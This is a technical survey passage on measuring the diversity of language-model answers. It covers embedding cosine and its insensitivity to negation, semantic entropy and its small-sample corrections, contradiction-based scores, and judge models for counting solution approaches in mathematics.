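Frias ran encoders on his collection of matched sentences to find out how much of the distance between two texts' embeddings comes from wording and how much from the decision each text expresses. The agent software he was auditing embeds two texts, computes their cosine similarity and compares it with a fixed cut-off, for example to decide whether a stored answer can be reused for a new question.

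Frias started with ten short sentences for each of two tasks, which were telling whether two hypotheses were the same and telling whether a rewritten instruction still kept its constraint. He paired each sentence with the same four kinds of variant as the street sentence, which made 80 pairs. He matched the word overlap of agreeing and opposing variants before running any encoder, then tested nine configurations of seven encoders.

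His main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not require choosing a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen opposing pair, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means the agreeing pair always has the higher cosine, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the opposing pair always has the higher cosine. Ten pairs of each kind allow 100 comparisons, so an AUROC of 0.82 means that the agreeing pair has the higher cosine in 82 of them, if there are no ties.

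| What cosine has to tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Close wording from distant wording, with the decision held fixed | 0.975 to 1.000 |
| Same decision from opposite decision, with word overlap held fixed | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Same decision from opposite decision, when agreements use distant wording and opposites use close wording | 0.000 in 13 of 18 tests, at most 0.040 in the other five |

Cosine detected the difference in wording almost perfectly, partly because Frias made that difference large. When he narrowed it, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93. The difference in decision was much harder to detect. A typical configuration ranked about three in four comparisons correctly, with median AUROCs of 0.740 and 0.728 on the two tasks, and the weakest did no better than chance.

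The last row uses some of the same pairs and the same encoders, and imitates the way people usually write opposites and paraphrases. A researcher with only that collection would conclude that embeddings reliably place opposites closer together than agreements. Frias nearly concluded this himself. A reversal had moved the embedding less than a restatement in all 180 comparisons, and for a while he treated this as a main result. Once he matched the overlap, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

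It is unclear which row best describes a language model's answers. The model samples each answer separately rather than editing another one, so opposite answers may differ in many words. But a model that uses the same stock sentences in every answer can easily produce something close to REVERSAL. The warning in the last row applies to such answers.

### A guard that never fired

Frias also audited a working system's check, which compared a rewritten instruction with the original and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. He gave the check 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms. The lowest cosine similarity among them was 0.832. One rewrite scored 0.9608 even though it changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it.

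The guard also flagged none of 15 faithful rewrites, whose cosines ranged from 0.869 to 0.993. This range overlaps so much with that of the broken rewrites that moving the cut-off would barely have helped. Even with the cut-off tuned on the test items, the average of the guard's accuracies on broken and faithful rewrites stayed below 0.58, where guessing gives 0.50. The AUROC was about 0.44 for negated instructions and even lower for instructions in which "must" had become "should" (0.000 in one collection and 0.125 in another).

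With these cosines, answers that conflict can have a lower dispersion score than answers that agree. Suppose ten answers split evenly between withholding the drug and administering it, with identical wording on each side. Twenty-five of the 45 pairs conflict, each at a distance of 0.0392, so the dispersion is 0.022 and the Vendi score is 1.10. Now suppose ten answers all agree, but every pair is as far apart as the most distant faithful rewrite was from its original. The dispersion is 0.131, six times as high, and the Vendi score is 1.86.

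### Embeddings do register negation

Some encoders can distinguish reversals from paraphrases, so the guard doesn't show that embeddings can't represent negation. Frias compared total reversals with paraphrases that kept as many of the original words, about 0.72 on his overlap measure. The encoder bge had an AUROC of 0.900 on the first task and 0.790 on the second, and mxbai had 0.895 and 0.820. These were the best two of the nine configurations, but three others also reached at least 0.815 on the first task. In eight of the 18 tests, the confidence interval was entirely above chance. Changing the encoder made more difference than changing the cut-off.

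*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), which examines encoders that match text with images, also suggests that embeddings contain information about negation. Putting "not" before the name of a thing moved the embedding by 31% of its length, and the shifts for different things pointed in broadly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.62. For vectors of length 1, the cosine distance is half the square of the shift, so a shift of 0.31 produces a distance of only 0.048. A consistent change in the embedding can therefore have very little effect on the similarity score.

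Cao made ordinary text encoders better at distinguishing paraphrases from negations without retraining them. He measured how much each dimension helped to place a sentence nearer its paraphrase than its negation, then gave the helpful dimensions more weight. In his harder test, an encoder has to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that mix negations with antonyms, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Eight recent encoders averaged 59% on this test, and 74% with weights learned from 200 examples.

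Even the encoders that register negation don't provide a usable cut-off. In Frias's collection, the best cosine cut-off for separating the same decision from the opposite one shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 between close and distant wording, so the right cut-off for a new pair of texts can't be determined in advance. He also tested every encoder configuration on both tasks with five cut-offs taken from existing software and vendors' advice. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

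Frias then tested some obvious repairs to the guard on its two collections of rewrites, the second of which came from a separate writing session. Replacing the encoder with mxbai gave 0.485 and 0.433, where 0.5 is chance. Using word overlap along with cosine, which he had predicted would work, gave 0.750 on the first collection but 0.533 on the second. Faithful rewrites had a word overlap of 0.11 to 0.50 with their originals in the first collection and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so a correction fitted to one writer's habits didn't suit another's. An entailment model had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first collection and 0.533 on the second (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71).

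These results come from a single-author preprint with only ten pairs in each cell. Most of the confidence intervals for the decision include chance, and the best result, 0.900, has an interval from 0.73 to 1.00. The sentences are mostly short instructions, generated by one model under one operator and labelled by one annotator. Frias used language models rather than independent people to challenge his claims. A larger study could produce quite different figures, but the contrast between the second and third rows of the table is more secure because the difference is so large and the encoders are the same.

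### Other studies of negation

Cao's study is larger, and its results are less extreme. He used a program to negate the first sentence in pairs that people had already rated for similarity. For pairs rated very similar, the eight encoders placed the original sentence nearer to its partner than to its negation 77% of the time. The negation was nearer in 52% of cases for pairs rated only roughly similar, and in 99% for almost unrelated pairs. Cao concludes that these encoders represent a negated sentence as roughly similar to the original.

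Word overlap probably accounts for much of the difference between the 77% figure and Frias's 180 failures out of 180. In one of Cao's examples, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" is paired with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Half of the distinct words in the two headlines occur in both, whereas Frias's restatements kept almost none of the original words. Even with these headlines, eight of nine encoders gave the negation a higher cosine than the partner, and the ninth gave a tie.

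Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" into the same sentence, so that both versions gained one word, and compared how similar each version's embedding was to the original's. The overlap between the two sets of similarities ranged from 0.02 for the best combination of encoder and text to 0.99 for the worst, where 0 means complete separation and 1 means none. For the best encoder on Dutch web sentences, the overlap rose from 0.09 on short sentences to 0.29 on the full range of lengths. If this effect continues as texts get longer, a "not" in an answer of several paragraphs will hardly move the embedding. The method is rough because they inserted the words at random positions, and a misplaced "not" may produce a broken sentence rather than an opposite one.

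*The Sound of Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in two encoders that match text with audio. Both placed a negated query at least as close to its affirmative counterpart as to a paraphrase of itself.

Retraining an encoder on negations helps it separate opposite statements but makes it worse at search. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four search encoders with and without extra examples of sentences that use nearly the same words but mean something else. Some of these examples contained negations, and others swapped roles, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The extra training pushed negations further from the originals but separated swapped roles less clearly. Search quality on unfamiliar data fell by 8% to 9% in three encoders and by 40% in the fourth. Ralev and colleagues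 argue that a single vector compared by cosine can't fully serve both search and the separation of such sentences.

A diversity score doesn't need good search results, so the loss in search quality may be acceptable. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes an encoder trained further on negated and hedged sentences, which would be a natural candidate for scoring diversity. Frias's failed repairs are a reason to test any such encoder on sentences from several writers before using it.

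### What a high or low dispersion allows one to say

High dispersion shows that the answers differ in something that affects their embeddings. They could reach different conclusions, but they could equally differ in subject matter, length or layout, or one answer could be off topic. Sentence-BERT did well in Tevet and Berant's content test, but the writers in that test could vary content by changing the subject, so the result doesn't establish that high dispersion reflects different conclusions. If the answers have similar lengths and layouts, and the encoder has passed a test with matched wording, high dispersion is decent evidence that their content differs. Even then, it doesn't show whether they reach different conclusions or, like DIFFERENT REASONS, support one conclusion in different ways.

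A low dispersion usually means that the answers discuss the same things in similar terms, but they may still disagree. The answers about the study drug would have a dispersion of 0.022 while splitting evenly on whether to give it. Somebody has to check the answers' conclusions before claiming that a model answers consistently. The closest pairs deserve as much attention as the most distant ones, because answers that differ by a missing "not" or a changed dose are likely to be close together.

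Comparing the dispersion of two models is safer than interpreting a single score, provided that the encoder, the scaling and the number of answers are the same for both. If one model has a dispersion of 0.30 and the other 0.15, the first produces more varied text, as measured by that encoder. Showing that its conclusions also vary more would require checking that the gap remains among answers of similar wording and length, then reading enough of those answers to see what they recommend.

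## Semantic entropy: grouping answers by mutual entailment

Word overlap and embedding distance both place two answers on a scale from similar to dissimilar. Semantic entropy instead relies on a yes-or-no judgment of whether two answers mean the same thing. Answers with the same meaning go into one group, and the score measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. If the grouping works, a model can phrase one conclusion in ten ways without raising the score.

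Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to predict when a model's answer is likely to be wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

### From answers to a score

The researcher samples several answers to one question, usually ten. An entailment model then compares them, and two answers belong to the same group only if each entails the other. An answer that gives an exact date and one that gives only the month therefore go into separate groups.

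Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer before comparing answers. The word "Paris" entails nothing on its own because it isn't a statement. After the question "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other.

The program goes through the answers in order and puts the first in a group of its own. It then checks each later answer for entailment, in both directions, against the first member of every existing group. An answer that matches none of them starts a new group. Ten answers need nine of these two-way comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ.

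This shortcut relies on the entailment model being consistent, which it sometimes isn't. Suppose it matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The entropy is 0 if B comes first, because all three answers end up in one group, but 0.64 if A comes first, because C gets its own group. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter, but they noticed no problem when they inspected their outputs.

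The last step applies the entropy formula to the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summing over all groups c

where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model answers the question about France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two leaves groups of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", there would have been nothing to merge and the entropy would have stayed at 0.94.

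Researchers estimate p(c) from the sample because they don't know the probability of every possible answer. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes two estimates that Farquhar and colleagues used. The first adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and divides by the total for the whole sample. The second, *discrete semantic entropy*, uses the share of sampled answers in each group instead. Counting works with any model, including commercial ones whose probabilities aren't available. McCabe and colleagues found that the two estimates gave nearly the same result on average.

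Entropy computed from answer probabilities can differ from entropy computed by counting answers, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Suppose two answers have different meanings, one has five tokens and the other ten, and every token has a probability of 0.8. Weighting by probability gives the shorter answer 75% of the weight and an entropy of 0.56, while counting each answer once gives 0.69. Kuhn and colleagues sometimes adjust for length to reduce this effect.

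The 2023 paper prints yet another estimator, which averages −log p over the groups, giving each group equal weight however improbable it is. Taken literally, this formula gives 1.20 for the Paris example instead of 0.33. A paper that reports semantic entropy therefore needs to state which formula it used.

### Short factual answers

An answer to a question like the one about France states a conclusion and little else. If the question has only one right answer, two answers in different groups usually can't both be right. For such questions, semantic entropy comes closer to detecting disagreement than any word-overlap or embedding score.

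In the earlier examples, accurate grouping gives a semantic entropy of 0.33 when nine of ten answers agree and one dissents, and 0 when all ten agree in different styles. The Vendi score and the log-determinant ranked these two sets in the opposite order. The ten answers that split evenly over whether to give a study drug had an embedding dispersion of only 0.022, but their semantic entropy is 0.69, the highest value possible with two groups.

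Kuhn and colleagues tested the score on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that a model has to answer from memory, and CoQA, a set of questions about a passage that the model can read. They sampled ten answers to each question from OPT, a language model with 30 billion parameters. AUROC here is the probability that a wrongly answered question has a higher score than a correctly answered one.

| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
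|---|---|---|
| Average number of groups, question answered correctly | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of groups, question answered wrongly | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of entropy without merging, adjusted for length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC of the number of groups | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Merging answers improved the predictions, though only by two or three points over length-adjusted entropy. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about diversity. The score rises when a model is likely to be wrong, which would happen if the groups matched different conclusions, but the experiment didn't test whether they did.

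### Neutral pairs and contradictions

The street sentences show what happens when answers contain more than a conclusion. The table assumes an entailment model that makes no mistakes and gives both sentences in a pair equal weight. The first sentence in each pair is "The city should close the street to cars" unless the table lists a different one. The last column gives a score that counts contradictions.

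| Pair | Relation between the sentences | Semantic entropy | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARAPHRASE | each entails the other | 0 | −2 |
| "The city should close the road to cars" | each entails the other | 0 | −2 |
| The same sentence plus "because fewer people would be hit" | entailment one way, neutral the other | 0.69 | −1 |
| DIFFERENT REASONS (both sentences give a reason) | neutral both ways | 0.69 | 0 |
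| REVERSAL | contradiction both ways | 0.69 | +2 |
| "Drivers must keep their access to that road" | contradiction both ways | 0.69 | +2 |

Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording here, as a diversity score should. Both sentences that agree with the first score 0, and both that oppose it score 0.69. A real entailment model might not classify PARAPHRASE and the first sentence as entailing each other, because PARAPHRASE doesn't mention the city and bans all traffic. If it classified either direction as neutral, the score would be 0.69.

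DIFFERENT REASONS also gets 0.69. Wanting to close the street to prevent injuries doesn't entail wanting to close it to help shops, so the two sentences form separate groups. The rule separates two answers whenever either fails to entail the other, whether they contradict each other or merely say different things. Even adding a reason to one of two identical answers raises the entropy from 0 to 0.69.

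Whether this is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Differences in reasons are substantive, and a score that ignored them would miss a change of approach. But semantic entropy is the same whether ten answers split five to five over closing the street or all want it closed and split five to five over why. It also rises when an answer includes a harmless extra fact.

Questions with several right answers can also raise the score without any disagreement. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 such questions, like "Name a continent on Earth".

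Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, also used the entailment model's third class. They compared every pair of chatbot replies in both directions and scored each contradiction +1, each neutral result 0 and each entailment −1. The sum is the contradiction score in the table, and it separates REVERSAL from DIFFERENT REASONS. A second version weights each contradiction and entailment by the model's confidence.

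They tested both versions of the contradiction score on the 200 dialogue sets from Tevet and Berant's content test. The rank correlation with the kind of set (varied or rephrased) was 0.59 for the basic version, 0.62 for the version with confidence, 0.59 for Sentence-BERT, 0.34 for distinct-n and 0.63 for human raters. The confidence intervals of the contradiction scores, Sentence-BERT and the human raters overlapped, so the test doesn't establish which is best.

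When Stasaski and Hearst counted neutral results as +1, like contradictions, the correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.24. They conclude that contradictions are more useful than neutral results for measuring diversity of meaning. This seems to be a serious concern for semantic entropy, which also treats neutral results and contradictions alike.

Their figures are not quite consistent, however. Five replies always give 20 comparisons, so if contradictions and neutral results both count +1 and entailments count −1, the score is 20 minus twice the number of entailments. The score and the number of entailments must then rank the sets in exactly opposite orders, and their correlations with human ratings should be equal in size and opposite in sign. But the reported correlations are 0.40 for the score and −0.65 for the number of entailments. Unless the number of comparisons varied, one of these figures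 is wrong, and the fall to 0.24 may be wrong too. The number of contradictions alone had a correlation of 0.46 with human ratings, so having few entailments predicted the ratings better than having many contradictions.

A single total also hides disagreement. If ten answers split seven to three between opposite recommendations, 21 of the 45 pairs contradict each other and 24 agree, so the total, counting both directions, is −6. Ten answers that make the same recommendation for ten unrelated reasons have a higher total, 0. The number of contradicting pairs, 21 in the first set and none in the second, describes the two sets much better.

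*Kernel Language Entropy*, a later extension of semantic entropy, replaces separate groups with graded similarities. In the version McCabe and colleagues tested, an entailment counts as 1, a neutral result as 0.5 and a contradiction as 0, and the score is an entropy computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix of these values. With their settings, PARAPHRASE scores 0.54, DIFFERENT REASONS 0.65 and REVERSAL 0.69. The order is right, but two answers that mean the same thing score nearly as high as two that contradict each other.

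### How accurate the grouping is

Semantic entropy depends on the entailment model judging answers correctly. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples from each dataset by hand and found that the grouping method was correct on 92.7% for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA (95.3% in the paper's appendix). These figures are from 2023 and cover short answers. On CoQA, ten answers formed fewer than two groups on average, so a method that put every answer in one group might also have scored well.

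In a newer and harder test, McCabe and colleagues generated 100 answers to each question with GPT-4o-mini. One person sorted the answers into groups by meaning, and the researchers checked how often each automatic method agreed with that person about whether two answers belonged in the same group.

| Grouping method | Questions with several groups | Questions with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Small entailment model | 85% | 89% |
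| GPT-4o-mini asked about entailment | 84% | 80% |
| Embedding distance, strictest cut-off | 82% | 77% |
| Embedding distance, loosest cut-off | 66% | 76% |

For the questions in the right-hand column, the person had put all the answers into a single group, so every disagreement with the person is a pair that the method wrongly split. The entailment methods wrongly split between 11% and 20% of pairs. If a method wrongly splits one answer from nine others, it gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong, or 20%, and the entropy is 0.33 when it should be 0. The entropy is also 0.33 when one answer really does differ in meaning from the other nine.

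Embedding distance did nearly as well as entailment with the strictest cut-off, perhaps because answers that name different things are easy to tell apart. The test included few answers that said opposite things in similar words, which are harder to separate with embeddings. Entailment models can also fail on such cases. The one Frias tried as a repair worked on the first of his two collections of rewrites but was close to chance on the second. Kuhn and colleagues found that grouping also becomes unreliable when very high temperatures make the answers nonsensical.

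A method that splits answers over small changes in wording makes consistent answers look contradictory, while one that overlooks a "not" groups contradictory answers together and hides real disagreement. Overall accuracy doesn't show which error is more common.

### Small samples and the ceiling of ln N

Even with perfect grouping, a small sample usually makes the measured entropy too low, because rare conclusions may not appear in it. Suppose a model recommends closing the street 95% of the time and keeping it open 5% of the time. The true entropy is 0.20. In about 60% of ten-answer samples (0.95 to the tenth power), every answer will recommend closing it, and the measured entropy will be 0.

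The bias is also noticeable when no conclusion is rare. A model that chooses evenly among five conclusions has an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61, but the entropy measured from ten answers averages about 1.38.

The number of answers also limits discrete semantic entropy. N answers can form at most N groups, each with a share of 1/N, so the entropy can't exceed ln N. This limit is 1.61 for five answers, 2.30 for ten and 4.61 for a hundred. One of McCabe and colleagues' questions asks for a piece by Beethoven, who wrote several hundred. A model that chose evenly among 700 pieces would have a true entropy of 6.55, but an estimate from ten answers could not exceed 2.30. Scores from different numbers of answers are therefore not comparable.

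Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the few they have seen. Their solution uses *singletons*, species that turn up only once. If a sample contains many singletons, it has probably missed others. McCabe and colleagues apply this idea to groups of answers. The *Good-Turing* estimate of how much of the range a sample has covered is

C = 1 − (number of groups with a single answer / number of answers)

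A correction known as the *Chao-Shen estimator* multiplies each group's share by C, which leaves room for unseen groups. It then divides each term of the entropy by the probability that a group of that size would appear in the sample at all:

corrected entropy = −Σ C p(c) log(C p(c)) / (1 − (1 − C p(c))ⁿ)

where n is the number of answers. Suppose ten answers form groups of six, two, one and one. The uncorrected entropy is 1.09. Two groups are singletons, so C is 0.8, and the corrected entropy is 1.42.

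The Good-Turing estimate fails at both extremes. If every answer is in its own group, C is 0 and the formula is undefined. If no group contains just one answer, C is 1 and the estimate equals the number of groups observed. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, which they calculate from the entailment model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. They use whichever is larger, or the second alone if every answer is in its own group.

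To test their version, they compared estimates from ten answers with semantic entropy from a hundred answers, for five models and four question collections. Their correction had the lowest average squared error in every case. On biomedical questions, which often have several right answers, the typical error (the square root of that average) fell from about 1.3–1.4 to 0.8–0.9. This is still large, given that an uncorrected estimate from ten answers cannot exceed 2.30. The reference values may also be slightly too low because they come from finite samples.

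The correction can overshoot when a rare answer appears early. On three questions with one model, the corrected score from a hundred answers was at least ten times the reference value. The correction also takes the groups as given, so it can add to the error if the entailment model wrongly splits off an answer. That answer becomes a singleton, which raises the formula's estimate of how much the sample missed.

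### Long answers with many claims

Mutual entailment is harder to satisfy with longer answers, because everything in each answer has to follow from the other. If two answers each make ten claims and have a 90% chance of agreeing on each one, independently, they agree on all ten only 35% of the time. With thirty claims, they agree on all of them only 4% of the time.

When nearly every answer has its own group, the score is close to ln N for almost any question, where N is the number of answers. Ten essays that all recommend closing a street would score about 2.30 (ln 10) because they mention different cities, dates or costs, which is about the same score as ten essays that disagree about closing it.

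Most tests of semantic entropy avoid this problem by keeping answers short. McCabe and colleagues limited answers to 100 tokens, and asked for a single brief sentence when testing how well the scores detected wrong answers. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that applying the method to summaries would first require better ways of identifying paraphrases. Results from quiz questions therefore only weakly support using semantic entropy on policy advice or essays. A researcher could compare answers one claim at a time, but would then have to decide which claims matter.

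### One wrong answer, repeated

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets, the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions where all its answers fell into one group. This share depends heavily on the questions and the model. The paper's precision figures for two models and two datasets seem to imply that about 14% to 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong.

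Popular misconceptions are a likely source of such errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit false beliefs that many people hold. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models, where chance is 0.50.

Classifiers using the same models' internal activations reached 0.80 to 0.94. The comparison is uneven because the classifiers were trained on labelled examples and tested on answers supplied by the dataset, while semantic entropy uses no labels and is computed from answers the model writes itself. The models are also small, and two of them are versions of GPT-2. Still, the semantic entropy result is what we would expect if a model has learned a misconception well enough to repeat it.

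Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only *confabulations*, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D, although the instructions are identical. They had already excluded errors that a model makes consistently because of bad training data, which they treat as a separate problem.

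Semantic entropy is 0 when a model always gives the same wrong answer. That is the correct score for diversity, because the model's conclusions don't vary, but it makes the metric less useful for detecting errors. The agreement is not evidence that the answer is true. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model whose answers to a maths question agree on a wrong result, although its internal state resembles one associated with uncertainty.

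Agreement may not even extend to other wordings of the same question. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took factual questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then tried other prompts with the same meaning. Some of these prompts produced wrong answers, some of them given with high certainty. Sampling one prompt ten times can't reveal this, because a low semantic entropy describes only the answers to that prompt. Researchers would need to vary the wording to test whether a conclusion holds more broadly.

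Ma and colleagues try to get some information about reliability when all the answers agree. Their score, *semantic energy*, keeps the groups but replaces probabilities with logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Softmax discards the logits' overall size, so two tokens with logits of 12 and 10 get the same probabilities as two with logits of 2 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that larger logits are a sign that a model has had enough training on similar material, so they average the logits of the chosen tokens in each answer and treat a higher average as lower uncertainty.

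When all the answers to a question fall into one group, semantic entropy is always 0, so its AUROC on such questions is 50%. Semantic energy's AUROC on them was between 59% and 67%, and across all questions it was three to six points higher than semantic entropy's. These gains are useful but modest. They come from two models and two sets of short factual questions, and semantic energy requires access to the logits. McCabe and colleagues also found that several alternatives to semantic entropy, including Kernel Language Entropy and their own estimate of the number of groups, were better at detecting wrong answers. But better error detection doesn't make a score a better measure of diversity, because ten answers in one group share one conclusion whatever their logits.

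## Different reasoning behind the same answer

Semantic entropy can rise when answers reach different conclusions, and also when they give different reasons for the same conclusion. To find out whether a score responds to reasoning alone, a researcher needs answers that reach the same conclusion in different ways. Competition mathematics is a convenient source because a problem usually has one correct answer, and a program can check each solution against it. If the researcher keeps only correct solutions, the entropy over final answers is 0, and any remaining substantive difference is in the approach.

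Lee and colleagues print six solutions from one model to the same geometry problem. In triangle ABC, AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, and the bisector of the angle at C meets AB at D. The task is to find the length of CD. All six solutions use the angle bisector theorem to find that AD = 5 and DB = 4. Four then apply a standard formula for the length of a bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. They all arrive at 4√10.

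The solutions count as one approach if dividing AB matters most, and as three if the tool used to find the final length matters most. None of them uses the shortest method, which is to notice that the triangle has a right angle at B and use Pythagoras' theorem to get CD² = 12² + 4² = 160.

"Correct" usually means only that the final answer is right. Two of the six solutions wrongly put the right angle at A, but they never use that claim, so their final answer is still right.

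### What people count as a different approach

Lee and colleagues define a different approach in terms of tools, setup and viewpoint. To test this definition, they collected 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems and checked both the intermediate steps and the answers by hand. Each problem had two pairs that they thought used the same approach and two that they thought did not. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees labelled the pairs, with two labelling each pair.

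The two annotators agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%. If half of all labels were "different", Cohen's kappa is 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

People with technical training agreed 91% of the time on intermediate algebra but only 67% of the time on both geometry and counting and probability. On the same assumption, the kappas are about 0.82 for algebra and 0.34 for each of the other two subjects, which means agreement was good on algebra and rather poor on the others. The researchers settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves, so the reference labels for those pairs partly reflect their view of what an approach is.

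### Shared setup and rewording

Lee and colleagues compared these labels with bigram distance and the cosine distance between embeddings. Both distances were sometimes large for solutions that use the same approach and small for solutions that use different ones. In one example, two solutions use the discriminant of a quadratic equation but arrange the algebra differently, while a third uses another method with similar notation. Both distances were larger between the two discriminant solutions than between one of them and the third.

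One cause is *shared scaffolding*, the text that most correct solutions contain whatever their approach, such as the restated problem, the usual first steps and the formatting of the answer. To measure it, the researchers calculated what share of a problem's correct solutions contain each word or symbol, then averaged these shares over the text. The median across problems was 61.2%, which somewhat overstates the scaffolding because words like "the" count too. When they split the problems at the median, both scores were much worse at separating approaches in the half with more overlap. Each half has only ten problems, but the result is what one would expect if only a few lines distinguish the approaches and most of the text is shared.

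The other cause is rewording. The researchers generated three paraphrases of each solution at each of two levels. The lighter level changed only local wording or notation, for example by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. The heavier level also changed the presentation, for example from compact to verbose. After even the lighter rewording, solutions with the same approach were further apart than the original solutions with different approaches. The heavier rewording added little further distance.

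This repeats, in mathematics, the result in which PARAPHRASE scored higher than DIFFERENT REASONS on word overlap. The researchers deliberately made the test one-sided by rewording the same-approach pairs and leaving the others alone. It shows that a modest change of notation can outweigh a change of approach, but not how often this happens when a model samples all its solutions in the same way.

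### Comparing solutions step by step

If setup and notation are the trouble, an obvious remedy is to summarise each solution before comparing it. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, do this with a language model that reduces each solution to a short list of steps. An encoder turns every step into a vector. For each step in the shorter list, the program finds the closest step in the longer one, and the score is the average of these distances:

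D(A, B) = (1/m) × Σᵢ minⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ))

where a₁ to aₘ are the steps of the shorter solution and the bⱼ are those of the longer one. The order of the steps doesn't matter. If one solution merely spells out the other in more detail, every step of the shorter one has a close match and the score stays low.

However, averaging over steps brings back part of the scaffolding problem. Suppose two solutions to the triangle problem have three steps each, and the first two steps match at a distance of 0.05 each. If the decisive third steps are 0.50 apart, the score is only 0.20. More shared steps would lower it further.

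Ju and colleagues tested the score on 100 problems, each with at least ten candidate solutions. Each method had to pick the two most different solutions to a problem, and a judge model decided whether they used different strategies. Picking at random succeeded on 27% of problems, embeddings of the full text on 40%, embeddings of the summaries on 48%, and reasoning path divergence on 53%. Summarising clearly helped, but the step-by-step matching added five more problems, which could easily be luck. The researchers didn't test a word-overlap score.

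Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the 53%. They drew the hundred problems from a pool of 1,600 and had a judge model rate the whole pool. For 58% of the problems, it judged that all the solutions followed essentially one strategy. If so, even a perfect method could find two different strategies for only about 42% of problems. Chance in the choice of the hundred might explain some of the gap, but a more likely explanation is that the two judge prompts set different thresholds for what counts as a strategy.

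### Grouping solutions with a judge model

A judge model can also sort the solutions into groups directly, which produces a count of approaches instead of a distance. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a problem, its correct solutions and their definition of an approach. In early trials it made too many groups, separating solutions because of notation, formatting or an extra check at the end. They therefore added a rule to merge solutions whenever the distinction between them is ambiguous or mostly about presentation. Their prompt lists differences that don't count, including variable names, the order of steps and equivalent reformulations. They also instructed the judge that two solutions usually belong together if one sentence could explain why both work. With these rules, the judge should err towards reporting too few approaches.

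The judge sorts the solutions in two rounds. It first groups them in batches of up to eight, then groups one representative from each resulting group. Every other solution stays with its representative, so the second round can't undo a wrong merge from the first.

Lee and colleagues wrote the prompt using a separate set of problems, then tested it on the 80 labelled pairs. They repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 5 to see whether the results depended on one company's model. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

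| Pairs on which the judge matched the reference label | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 pairs | 68 (85%) | 68 (85%) |
| The 64 on which both annotators agreed | 62 (97%) | 57 (89%) |
| The 16 disputed pairs | 6 (38%) | 11 (69%) |

GPT-5.2 misjudged only two of the clear pairs but did no better than chance on the disputed ones, so its overall accuracy of 85% depends on how many disputed pairs a collection contains. Sixteen disputed pairs are too few to show which judge handles them better.

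The researchers reached the same main conclusions with either judge, but the counts differed. GPT-5.2 counted 2.30 approaches on average in 16 correct solutions from one untrained base model, and Claude Sonnet 5 counted 2.13, so a difference of that size between two papers with different judges means very little.

A count of approaches is also uninformative if the problem allows only one. Lee and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 propose four approaches to each problem and a smaller model try to carry them out. They kept problems for which at least three distinct approaches led to the correct answer. Only 0.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, passed this filter, compared with 33% of MATH, a harder collection, and 49% of OlympiadBench, which is harder still. Low diversity on easy problems may therefore be due to the problems rather than the model.

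Varying the approach to a problem can make the final answer more accurate. Researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 16 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer as final. That answer was right 65.2% of the time when all 16 solutions followed one plan and 71.6% of the time when they covered four. The researchers designed the comparison so that the average quality of a single solution would be the same in both cases.

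### Telling two approaches from three
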